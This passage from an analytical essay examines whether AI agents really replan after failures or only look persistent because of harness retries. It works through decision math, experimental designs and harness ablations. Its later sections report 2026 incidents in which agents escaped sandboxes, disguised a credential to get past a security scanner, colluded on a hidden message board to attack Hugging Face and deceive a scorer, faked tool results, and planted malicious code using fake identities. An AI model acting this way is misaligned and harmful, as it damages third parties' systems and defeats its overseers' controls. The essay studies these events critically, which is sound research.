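V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. c_R and c_P are the resources needed to repair and rebuild the plan, while D_R and D_P measure how far each result departs from the old plan. σ weights these departures by the trouble they cause people or programs relying on the old plan. W is the value of stopping, for example by handing the problem to a person.

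Suppose the sales agent has ten steps left, V is 20 and each changed step subtracts 0.5 for its effect on others. Rebuilding the plan subtracts 4 and changes eight steps, so it is worth 20 − 4 − 4 = 12. If the failure affects one step, a repair might subtract 1, reduce quality by 1 and change one step, so it would be worth 20 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 17.5. If the failure affects most of the plan, a repair might subtract 6, reduce quality by 6 and change six steps, so it would be worth 20 − 6 − 6 − 3 = 5. The agent should repair the small fault and rebuild after the large one. If handing the problem to the user were worth 14, the agent should still repair the small fault, but after the large one it should stop and hand the problem over.

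How far a fault spreads depends on the plan's structure. If each step in a ten-step plan needs the one before it, a fault in a randomly chosen step leaves an average of 5.5 steps to check, including the faulty one. If the plan is instead five independent pairs, with the second step in each pair needing the first, the average is 1.5. A small repair can therefore be the right response to an error message in one plan, while the same message in another plan can be a good reason to start over.

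Diagnosis also uses resources, and it is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the large and small faults are equally likely and handing over isn't an option. Without a diagnosis, repairing is worth 11.25 on average and rebuilding is worth 12. With a diagnosis, the agent can repair the small fault and rebuild after the large one, for an average of 14.75, so the diagnosis is worth up to 2.75. If the agent already knows that the damage is extensive, it should rebuild at once. The log would then contain a change of method but no diagnosis, even though the choice was sound.

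Tewari also shows that it can be best to keep following a damaged plan, even one the agent would never choose if starting over, provided that changing it would set the agent back more than the damage does. The model has no option for sending the same request again, so this is its closest case to repetition. Tewari checked the theorems numerically but compared them only loosely with published experiments, so the model explains what a sensible agent would do and is not evidence of what real agents do.

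### Does a stated diagnosis cause the change?

When an agent writes "the database is down, so I'll use the backup" and then opens the backup, the diagnosis appears to have led to the switch. Singh and colleagues' results give this some support. For all seven models, runs succeeded more often when a diagnosis came before the revision, by 16 to 44 percentage points.

But easy obstacles could produce the same pattern. If the cause is obvious from the error message, an agent is more likely both to name the cause and to fix it, even if naming it doesn't help fix it. The figures come from different runs on obstacles of different difficulty, so they can't rule this out.

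In individual runs, too, an agent's explanation of an error doesn't always match its actions. In one task, a hidden character in the first line of a script stopped it from starting. GPT-5.4-mini suspected the first line or Windows-style line endings, but never looked for the character and ran the script in a way that skipped the broken line. It passed all 15 tests without confirming its explanation. In another task, GPT-OSS-120B found four output files instead of three. It blamed a blank line in the input, but the cause was a repeated header. It then tried to delete a file that didn't exist and declared the task complete.

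An agent can correctly state what went wrong and still not change course. Pei and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged an error and then repeated the action that had caused it. In Singh and colleagues' tests, models went straight from a diagnosis to a retry between 4% and 17% of the time, depending on the model.

Stronger evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained an agent to label its own actions. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 29.5% of new changed tasks after training on pairs of original and changed tasks. This rose to 32.6% when a prompt required the model to tag each command with a purpose, such as "diagnose" or "revise", and to 37.9% in a version trained with these tags from the start. Having to state a purpose may therefore help a model choose what to do, but success on the original tasks also rose, so the benefit wasn't specific to recovery.

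The researchers trained further versions with small rewards for particular behaviours. One reward favoured new fixes after the agent had tagged a command as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures followed by such a tag within two calls rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on the changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed more than doubled. With extra rewards for checking the result and finishing properly, the tags remained almost as common, at 84.7%, and success was 38.8%, barely higher than without any of these rewards.

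The rewards were based on the tags and on visible patterns in the commands, not on whether a diagnosis was correct. Training could therefore make the agent look much more reflective without making it better at recovering. Tags are cruder than written explanations, and results from one small model may not hold for larger ones. Still, an evaluator who ranked these agents by the number of diagnoses in their logs would have ranked them wrongly.

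A better test is whether a different failure would have led to a different action. Suppose the sales agent writes that the database is down and opens the backup. If it opens the backup just as often after an error about a misspelt column name, or after no error at all, then the failure did not influence its choice, even though the diagnosis was true and the choice sensible.

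## Which experiments separate the model's part from the harness's?

To find out whether a different failure would have led to a different action, an experimenter has to change only the failure. The experimenter can measure the harness's contribution in the same way, by switching off one of its features and repeating the tasks.

### Changing one thing at a time

Five settings can make a series of attempts look more or less like replanning.

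| What the experimenter changes | What the comparison measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries on or off | How much of the success rate depends on the harness starting new attempts | Whether those attempts made any use of the failure |
| Failed attempt shown or hidden | The overall effect of having the failure in the context | Whether the error message mattered, or only the presence of the old attempt |
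| Temperature | How much of the variety comes from random sampling | Whether the model is also better or worse at the task at that temperature |
| An instruction to keep going, present or absent | How often the model would otherwise have stopped | Whether it continues with a new method or repeats the old one |
| The reason for the failure | Whether the next action depends on what went wrong | How the model gets from the reason to the action |

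These settings can affect one another. Suppose the sales agent can get the right total only from the invoices, and each run is limited to five attempts. The 10% and 41% below come from the earlier example, and the other two figures are invented.

| | Failed attempts hidden | Failed attempts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries off | 10% | 55% |
| Automatic retries on | 41% | 70% |

With automatic retries off and failures hidden from the model, the run ends after one attempt. Turning on retries and showing the model its failures raises success by 60 points. Retries add 31 points when failures are hidden but only 15 when they are visible, because a model that can see its failures already solves some of the tasks that a blind retry would have solved. The harness's share of the 60 points therefore depends on whether the effect of retries is measured with failures hidden or visible.

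Temperature and the visibility of the failure probably interact. Hiding the failed attempt gave Verma's models varied retries at a temperature of 0.8, but made Gumaan's model repeat itself under greedy decoding. Changing five two-way settings one at a time from a single baseline takes only six conditions, but will miss effects like this. Testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 conditions. With 50 tasks and 20 runs of each task per condition, that is 32,000 runs instead of 6,000. A smaller design tests all combinations only for the settings that probably interact.

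Some combinations are useful as checks. If the harness hides the failure, changing the reason for it should not affect the next action. If it does, the information has probably reached the model another way, for example through a leftover file.

Experiments that vary the instructions need particular care, because one prompt often changes several things. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) broke simulated tools at fixed points in 400 tasks. They tested nine models at a temperature of 1, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. When the fault was visible and temporary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.0% of tasks with the ordinary prompt and 75.5% with the second prompt. The prompt clearly made a difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the recovery advice.

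A harness can also enforce an instruction. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for small models that run on a laptop. When the model claims to be finished, the harness checks the model's files and rejects the claim if something is wrong. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text did not close the gap, so for these small models the rejections had an effect beyond that of the instruction alone.

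### Does the reason for the failure change the next action?

In the sales example, the experimenter now blocks the live database (A) and shows the model one of two errors. Error X reads "Database offline. Last night's backup is available." Error Y reads "March refunds missing. See invoices." Suppose repeated sampling gives these results:

| | A: database | B: backup | C: invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
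| Fresh context | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After error X | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| After error Y | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

distance = ½ × Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the probabilities of action i in the two conditions. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two conditions never lead to the same action. Between X and Y it is ½ × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so half of the agent's choices would have to change to turn one row into the other.

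Other kinds of agent give different results:

| Agent | Choices after either error (A, B, C) | Distance from fresh context | Distance between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Usually repeats A | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Usually switches to B | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Responds to the reason | As in the table above | 0.5 after X, 0.6 after Y | 0.5 |

After error X, an agent that switches to the backup out of fixed habit changes its choices exactly as much as the responsive agent does. Comparing an agent's behaviour before and after a failure therefore can't distinguish habit from replanning. An experiment can distinguish them by comparing the agent's behaviour after failures with two different reasons.

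An agent could acquire such a habit from its own notes. In one case in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Mistral Large 4 chose its tool well, but the tool failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson to switch to another tool immediately after a failed database operation, whether or not the failed one can be retried. If a harness put that lesson in every later prompt, the agent would look flexible while ignoring the reason for each failure.

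Small samples exaggerate the distance. Two sets of 20 choices from the fresh context will differ by about 0.16 on average, and two sets of 100 by about 0.07, even though nothing has changed. To judge a measured distance, the experimenter can pool the samples from both conditions, split them at random many times, and count how often the split produces a distance at least as large. The list of actions should also include stopping, since one reason may call for a new method and another for a report to the user.

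A model's response to a change of wording can also look like sensitivity to reasons. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how models resend requests after a timeout. A safe resend reuses the request's idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Under the same service rules, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 10 of 40 decisions when another key in the prompt was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when that other key was labelled "Alternative key string".

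For the choice of whether to reuse the key, the distance is 0.725, larger than the distance between X and Y. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the key every time. A fair test should therefore word each reason in several ways and check that changing the reason has a larger effect than changing the wording. It should also vary the order of listed options, because in a separate test, putting the retry option first made Terra and GPT-5.4 choose it 17 to 27 points less often.

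If the error messages distinguish temporary faults from permanent ones, comparing how often the agent resends the failed call after each is more informative than comparing recovery rates. With the failure-aware prompt, the models Zhu and colleagues tested recovered from 81.4% of visible temporary faults and 38.1% of visible permanent ones. An agent that always resends the failed call would also recover from more temporary faults than permanent ones, because resending fixes only temporary faults.

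### When the reason also rules out the backup

Errors X and Y each name a source that works, so a model could pass by following the hint. A harder test uses an error that gives a reason ruling out both A and B without mentioning B.

Suppose the context states that the company backs up its database every night. If the error reads "March sales deleted this morning", last night's backup still has them. If it reads "March sales never imported", the backup can't have them either, and the agent needs the invoices. Both errors mean that the database has no March sales, and neither names another source.

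An agent that understands the difference might choose A, B and C with probabilities of 5%, 80% and 15% after the deletion, and 5%, 15% and 80% after the failed import. The distance between the two distributions is 0.65. An agent with a habit of switching to the backup would open it equally often in both cases, and would usually get the wrong total after the failed import. The experimenter has to check the direction of the change as well as its size, because an agent that reversed the two cases would also score 0.65.

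Passing this test shows that the reason affects the agent's choice, but not that the agent worked out what the reason meant for the backup. During training, the model may have seen many cases in which "never imported" led someone to the original documents. A learned rule linking that error to that fix would produce the same choices.

To test for such a rule, the experimenter can keep the error the same and change the background. In one version, the backup is a copy of the database, and in the other, the shop's tills send their sales directly to it. After the error "March sales never imported", the backup is useless in the first version and fine in the second. A rule based on the error alone gives a distance of 0 between the two versions, so an agent that passes must be combining the error with something else in its context. A more general learned rule could still explain a pass, and no set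 of behavioural tests can exclude every such rule. But an agent that passes with many unfamiliar combinations is more likely to cope with new obstacles.

### Sampling from a saved decision point

Replaying a saved context measures these probabilities more efficiently than complete runs, because two runs may have diverged long before the failure. The experimenter saves the exact context just after the failure, along with the tool descriptions and settings, and calls the model with this input many times, recording only its next action each time. The experimenter then replaces the error message and repeats the calls. Any difference in the actions beyond sampling noise must come from the new message.

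Each sample takes only one model call, but the model has to process the whole saved context. Testing 4 error messages at each of 20 decision points, with 50 samples per combination, takes 4,000 calls. At 30,000 tokens per context, that is 120 million tokens of input, although servers can reuse computation for text they have already processed. The same number of complete runs, at 30 calls each, would take 120,000 calls. To learn whether the chosen action eventually succeeds, the experimenter also has to continue each sample from its own copy of the files and services as they were at the decision point.

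Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, used a design close to this one. They tested 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on errors that required retrying, correcting the call or stopping. They kept the error the same and changed how the harness presented it. In some conditions, the harness also added a note describing the failure and the appropriate kind of response.

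The way the harness presented an error could determine whether the model gave up. When a tool refused access and the harness returned only the error, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases. When the harness removed the failed call and added a note to the user's original request, the model stopped in only 2%, even though the note said that retrying could not help. When the harness kept the failed call and sent the same note as a new message, the model stopped every time. The model's persistence in the 2% condition therefore depended on the layout of the context, though someone who saw only a log from that condition could attribute it to the model alone.

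Stronger wording did not help a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. With the failed call removed, it did not stop in any of 60 cases, even when the note ended "Do not call any tool again." A new message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60 cases.

The notes named the right kind of action, so these experiments measure how well models follow guidance, not whether they can diagnose a failure unaided. Woo and colleagues also used greedy decoding on software that gives identical output every time, which makes the comparisons exact but can't show how far the probabilities moved. An action's probability might rise from 51% to 95% without any visible change, while a rise from 49% to 51% might look like a complete reversal.

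Taking more samples from one decision point improves the estimate for that point but gives little information about others. A further test covered 30 failure points from six real coding sessions, with three kinds of error at each, for 90 cases in total. Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly 57.8% of the time with the failed exchange in its context and 45.6% without it. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.027. Leaving out one session raised it to as much as 0.077, so the evidence is weaker than 90 cases might suggest.

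Replaying saved decisions can also separate judgement from luck. After a timeout, an agent often can't know whether its request went through, so Liu and colleagues replay each decision in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent saw. Resending an order might complete it in one situation and duplicate it in another, so an evaluator who looked at only one outcome could reward a reckless choice.

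### Switching off parts of a harness

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, measured how much a language model added to a harness that plays Battleship, a game of searching a grid for hidden ships. Their version of the game has unreliable observations and limits the number of shots and questions. They built the harness in four layers and played 54 games with each version of the harness.

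| Layer added | Language model used? | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates where the ships are and fires at the likeliest square | No | 27 |
| Plans its shots and questions | No | 40 |
| Revises its policy by fixed rules when confidence is low | No | 30 |
| Lets a language model write some of the revisions | On 4.3% of turns | 29 |

One way to measure a part's contribution is to subtract the harness's performance without that part from the performance of the whole harness. This works only if the experimenter can remove the part without changing the others. When a single prompt asks a model to estimate, plan and revise, deleting the planning instructions may also change how it estimates and revises.

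The planning layer, which is ordinary code, produced the largest gain here, 13 extra wins. Jung and Son report that the confidence intervals with and without planning do not overlap, but the ranges they give, 37.1 to 62.9% without planning and 61.1 to 83.9% with it, overlap slightly. The gain is probably still real, although the 54 games used only 18 different boards.

In one game, the harness changed its approach on turns 2, 12 and 15 and won with the revision rules on, but used all 40 shots and lost with them off. No language model took part in the win, although its log looks like an agent rethinking its plan. Over all 54 games, the rules made almost no difference, with 30 wins when they were on and 31 when they were off. The drop from 40 wins has another possible cause, because the version with revision rules also asked questions at different times.

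The model contributed little with this harness in this game. It was a small model running on a local machine, and the harness rarely called it. GPT-5-mini won 42 games when it chose every move without the harness's planning.

A harness can also help by carrying information between attempts. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents, AIDE and ML-Master, that write and test machine-learning programs. Each develops several versions of a program in separate branches. Originally, only the attempt to repair a failed program received its error message, so other branches kept making the same mistake. The researchers added a component that keeps a shared list of failed code patterns and known fixes and puts it in every branch's prompt.

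With the same model, GPT-5-mini, the share of bugs fixed at the first attempt rose from 41.4% to 72.4%. In AIDE, the share of programs that repeated an earlier bug fell from 46% to 7.8%. A branch could now avoid an error that had never occurred in that branch, which would look like foresight to someone who read only its log.

This comparison measures the effect of the whole new component, which also ended branches after a timeout or an empty log, so the gain can't all be credited to the list of failures. The first-attempt figures also cover different bugs, because the list prevented many from occurring. Testing the failures, the fixes and the stopping rule separately would show what each contributed, and a list of unrelated bugs could serve as a placebo.

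In another experiment with ML-Master, Au and colleagues added a rule that rewarded the agent for tuning its models, which led it to write code that crashed. The harness marked the programs as faulty in the agent's memory but did not include the reason, and the agent kept trying variants of the same approach. These were stereotyped retries, but the model never had the information it needed to replan.

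### Why harness effects can look huge or tiny

Two comparisons of complete harnesses seem to give conflicting results about how much the harness matters. In the Terminal-Bench results from Li and colleagues, changing the harness reversed the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks and attributed only 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the harness.

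Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Variance measures how much individual results differ, and for a pass-or-fail test most of it comes from differences between tasks and between runs. If half the runs use a harness with success rate p₁ and half use one with p₂, the harness explains this share of the variance:

share = ((p₁ − p₂) / 2)² / (m × (1 − m))

Here m is the average of the two rates. Claude's success rate fell from 57.1% in OpenHands to 30.2% in PI, a 27-point drop that explains only about 7% of the variance. In the study by Dan and colleagues, the model Inkling ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on the harness, which explains 1.3% of the variance. The choice of model explained only 2.7% of the variance in that study, but few people would conclude that the model hardly matters.

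GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95.6% and 97.7% of the software tasks in every harness, so these tasks also left little room for their scores to vary. On the harder Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3 solved 11.1% in PI and 28.6% in openJiuwen.

A model can have similar average results in two harnesses but solve different tasks in each. GLM-5.3 solved six more software tasks in PI than in a simpler harness called mini-swe-agent. But the outcome differed on 36 tasks, with 21 solved only in PI and 15 only in mini-swe-agent. The researchers counted one attempt per combination of task, model and harness, so they can't tell which of these differences came from the harness and which from chance. Such differences are part of the 65% of the variance that the task, model and harness averages don't explain.

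Retry rules affected the results too. Dan and colleagues gave a second attempt to any run that failed after timing out or being stopped by an infrastructure fault. This may have narrowed the gaps between harnesses that stall at different rates. Li and colleagues counted interrupted replies as failures, and 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI had them.

When a reply reached its maximum length, PI ended the run, whereas openJiuwen asked the model to continue. Across all tests, openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Automatic continuation therefore probably explains some of openJiuwen's advantage. To find out how much, the researchers would have to run openJiuwen on the same tasks with only that feature switched off.

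## What do published reports of persistent agents show?

In the summer of 2026, three organisations published accounts of agents that worked around obstacles for hours or days, sometimes by attacking real systems. None of the accounts comes from a controlled experiment. How much each shows about replanning depends on who started the attempts, how many runs there were, what the agent saw of its earlier failures, and whether its next step fitted the obstacle.

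### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models hit a restriction in their sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model "often kept trying", sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and later restored limited use.

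A model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules call for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and posted the result on GitHub. Earlier models gave up on that step.

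An hour of searching shows persistence, but it is weaker evidence of replanning. If a model tried something new every two minutes, and each try had a 3% chance of working regardless of what earlier tries revealed, it would succeed within an hour 60% of the time. An equally skilled model that stopped after three tries would succeed 9% of the time. The gap between the new model and the earlier ones could therefore come entirely from when they stopped, which may depend on the harness. OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier models had as much time, or whether any software told the new one to continue.

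The model may also have lost track of the instruction about Slack. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept one model aligned for longer. If the model did forget the instruction, it persisted in getting past the sandbox but didn't knowingly override the person who set the task.

The other main example is better evidence of replanning. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

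All of this happened in one run, and the agent's response was specific to the block. Chance could plausibly explain the sales agent's switch to the backup, because that agent opened the backup three times in ten anyway. But a model would hardly ever disguise a credential if nothing were scanning for it. The agent's stated reason is also some evidence of deliberate replanning, although agents' explanations don't always match their actions. The example can't show whether the model or an automatic message to continue started the attempt, because the model could have reasoned the same way after such a message.

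OpenAI gives no count for either example, so "often" could mean most of the sessions in which the model met a restriction, or a handful that someone noticed. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It warns in a footnote that the model would not necessarily take the same action each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. Each original incident was therefore one of several ways the run could have gone. Repeated replays without the new safeguards could have shown how often the model disguises the credential, but OpenAI gives no such figure.

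Some responses in the replays also fitted the obstacle badly. When stuck processes froze every command, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. When a resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines, and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. Both unwanted actions came just after a failure, but neither shows much understanding of what had gone wrong.

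### Tens of thousands of agents and one message board

A much larger incident began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started running agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software server. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

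About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards.

#### What the number of agents explains

With this many agents, unlikely discoveries become likely. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding something, there would be an 86% chance that at least one found it, by the same calculation as for rare misconduct. The attack needed only a few such discoveries. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and later a way to read files on its servers. Another agent then became able to run code there.

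Luck is a less convincing explanation for the message board itself. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Researchers at OpenAI also told METR that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May.

The 700 attackers did not all decide independently. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that the route into Hugging Face worked. If that agent had failed, far fewer might have attacked, even with the same models and tasks.

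ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Every legitimate attempt at these tasks fails, however the agent chooses it, while agents with solvable tasks tend to finish and stop running. If 35% of tasks were impossible and agents solved 80% of the others on the first day, 73% of the agents still running on the second day would have impossible tasks, so long records of failure would be expected.

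How long an agent ran also depended partly on OpenAI. Agents had budgets of different sizes, and many ran for several days. They left when they used up their budget or submitted a solution, according to SC Media's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Early on 12 July, many stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. Someone who saw only the message board might think the agents had given up.

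These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of misconduct. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents launched, and the investigators' main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board. That set would usually not include an agent that found its task impossible, said so and stopped.

#### One project, several runs

The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours after it set up the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of findings. The new agent noted that the founder had already inspected one piece of code, so it didn't need to inspect that code again. The new agent later directed hundreds of other agents.

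OpenAI launched two runs of the same task, and the first agent handed its work to the second. On the board this looks like one long investigation by a single determined agent, but neither agent carried the project from start to finish. The second agent used what the first had learned, so this wasn't blind resampling.

Some repetition came from the infrastructure. An agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) occasionally reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent actions from the transcript. Its messages stayed on the board, and one agent found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. An agent that tried something again after a reset might have had no record of its first attempt.

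METR does not describe what the harness did when an agent stopped calling tools, so it isn't clear how many attempts followed an automatic message. Agents also urged each other to continue. One had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it appears to have gone ahead. This attempt was model-initiated, since the agent could have refused, but it might well have stopped without that pressure.

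#### What the agents' reasoning adds

The best evidence that agents were acting on information is that they spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted it. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they worked together on large projects to deceive it.

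Random variation doesn't explain why hundreds of agents worked for days on the same nonexistent problem. They were acting on something they had read. But they were trying to avoid a failure they expected, which isn't quite the same as replanning after one they had seen.

Other episodes involve real failures. One agent volunteered for a risky experiment on its own container, announced that it would report back and then went silent. The others waited about ten minutes, concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. METR found that the agents were much more cautious about such experiments afterwards.

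On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. One agent saw that its credential was now invalid and told the board that this route no longer worked. Another received a 503 error, which means that a service is unavailable, decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. The agents responded differently and sensibly to the two errors, which resembles the test in which an experimenter changes only the reason for a failure. But this comparison involves only two agents, and much else about their situations differed.

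The attack itself was less closely connected to the agents' problem. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, marking 97 as interested in the scorer and 44 as also or instead exploring opportunistically. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Some thought Hugging Face might host part of the scoring system. Some also thought it might host the programs they had to break into, though METR couldn't work out why they believed that.

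The quotations need some caution. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. AI analysis agents found most of the examples, and the investigators could not check all of the analysis agents' work. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent being studied also faked tool results while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but the log is wrong about what the agent did in those places.

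Even so, the agents passed on findings, dropped approaches that had failed and divided up the remaining work, which blind resampling can't explain. The report is strong evidence that many of these agents replanned, but much weaker evidence about how often an agent working alone on an impossible task would behave this way.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

UK AISI ran its own security test later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world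 harm.

Nineteen actions in 122 runs might suggest a rate of 16%. But actions within a run aren't independent. An agent that has decided to deceive a maintainer may create several accounts and send several messages, and each could count as another action although they all follow from one decision. The run is therefore the better unit, which gives 10 out of 122, or 8%. Because the number of runs is small, the uncertainty is wide. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

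(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 runs out of 122, the interval is about 4.5% to 14%.

The rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. The remaining nine runs must therefore have been Mythos runs.

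| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The 8% figure describes none of these models well, and it depends on how often AISI ran each one. If each model had kept its own rate but all had been run equally often, the overall share would have been 3.4%. If all the models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten runs would be about 1 in 3,000.

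However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces the 19 actions mainly to "a single sustained line of activity by one agent". But the 17 Mythos actions came from nine runs, so no single run can have contributed more than nine of them. The line of activity probably continued from one run to the next, as the sales agent's half-finished script did. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the intervals in the table, and the difference between models is less certain than the one-in-3,000 figure suggests.

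Some responses did fit the obstacle. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. These responses would make little sense without the challenge, so they are good evidence that the agent replanned within that run. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence, but doesn't say in its public summary what the harness did when an agent stopped. The standard agent in AISI's own Inspect framework sends the model a message to proceed when it stops calling tools, so it would help to know whether these agents received such messages.

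The task instructions may have contributed too. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The summary doesn't give the number of runs with and without the mistake, or how many of each went wrong, so readers can't judge how much the mistake mattered.

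### What misled the ape-language researchers

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), also at UK AISI, had criticised this kind of evidence a year earlier in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that humans don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected striking moments, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

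The psychologist Herb Terrace began with the same hopes. He then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the right signs. He also asked whether the apes had simply learned to keep producing signs, more or less at random, until they got a treat.

Terrace's explanation closely matches the case of the sales agent that tries methods at random until one succeeds. An observer who records only the last and best combination will see skill in it, just as a reader sees determination in a log that ends with the invoices. The trainers' cues are like a harness's prompts to continue, because in both cases the observer credits the subject with something that came from outside.

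Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher helped GPT-4 in a widely repeated story, in which the model is said to have hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the plan was the model's.

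They also object to treating perfect behaviour as the baseline, since random variation alone will produce some bad actions. In one chess study, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board state in 74% of games, which they accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

The 2026 reports address some of these criticisms. They describe real actions on real systems, whereas many of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticised used contrived stories. AISI's report gives the number of runs and most of what a reader needs to compare models. OpenAI's July account is closer to the anecdotes Summerfield and colleagues had in mind, because it describes a few vivid cases without giving the total from which they were drawn. The Hugging Face investigation includes many numbers but no comparison group. ExploitGym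 could supply one, because most of its tasks are solvable. If agents with solvable tasks looked for ways to cheat nearly as often as agents with impossible tasks, the impossible tasks could not be the main cause of that behaviour.

### Does it matter who caused the retry?

One reply is that these distinctions don't matter to the victim. Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether each agent reasoned its way in or a harness kept sampling until an attempt worked. People deploy models and harnesses together, so the risk comes from the combination. AISI similarly says that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new" and that this "alone warrants attention".

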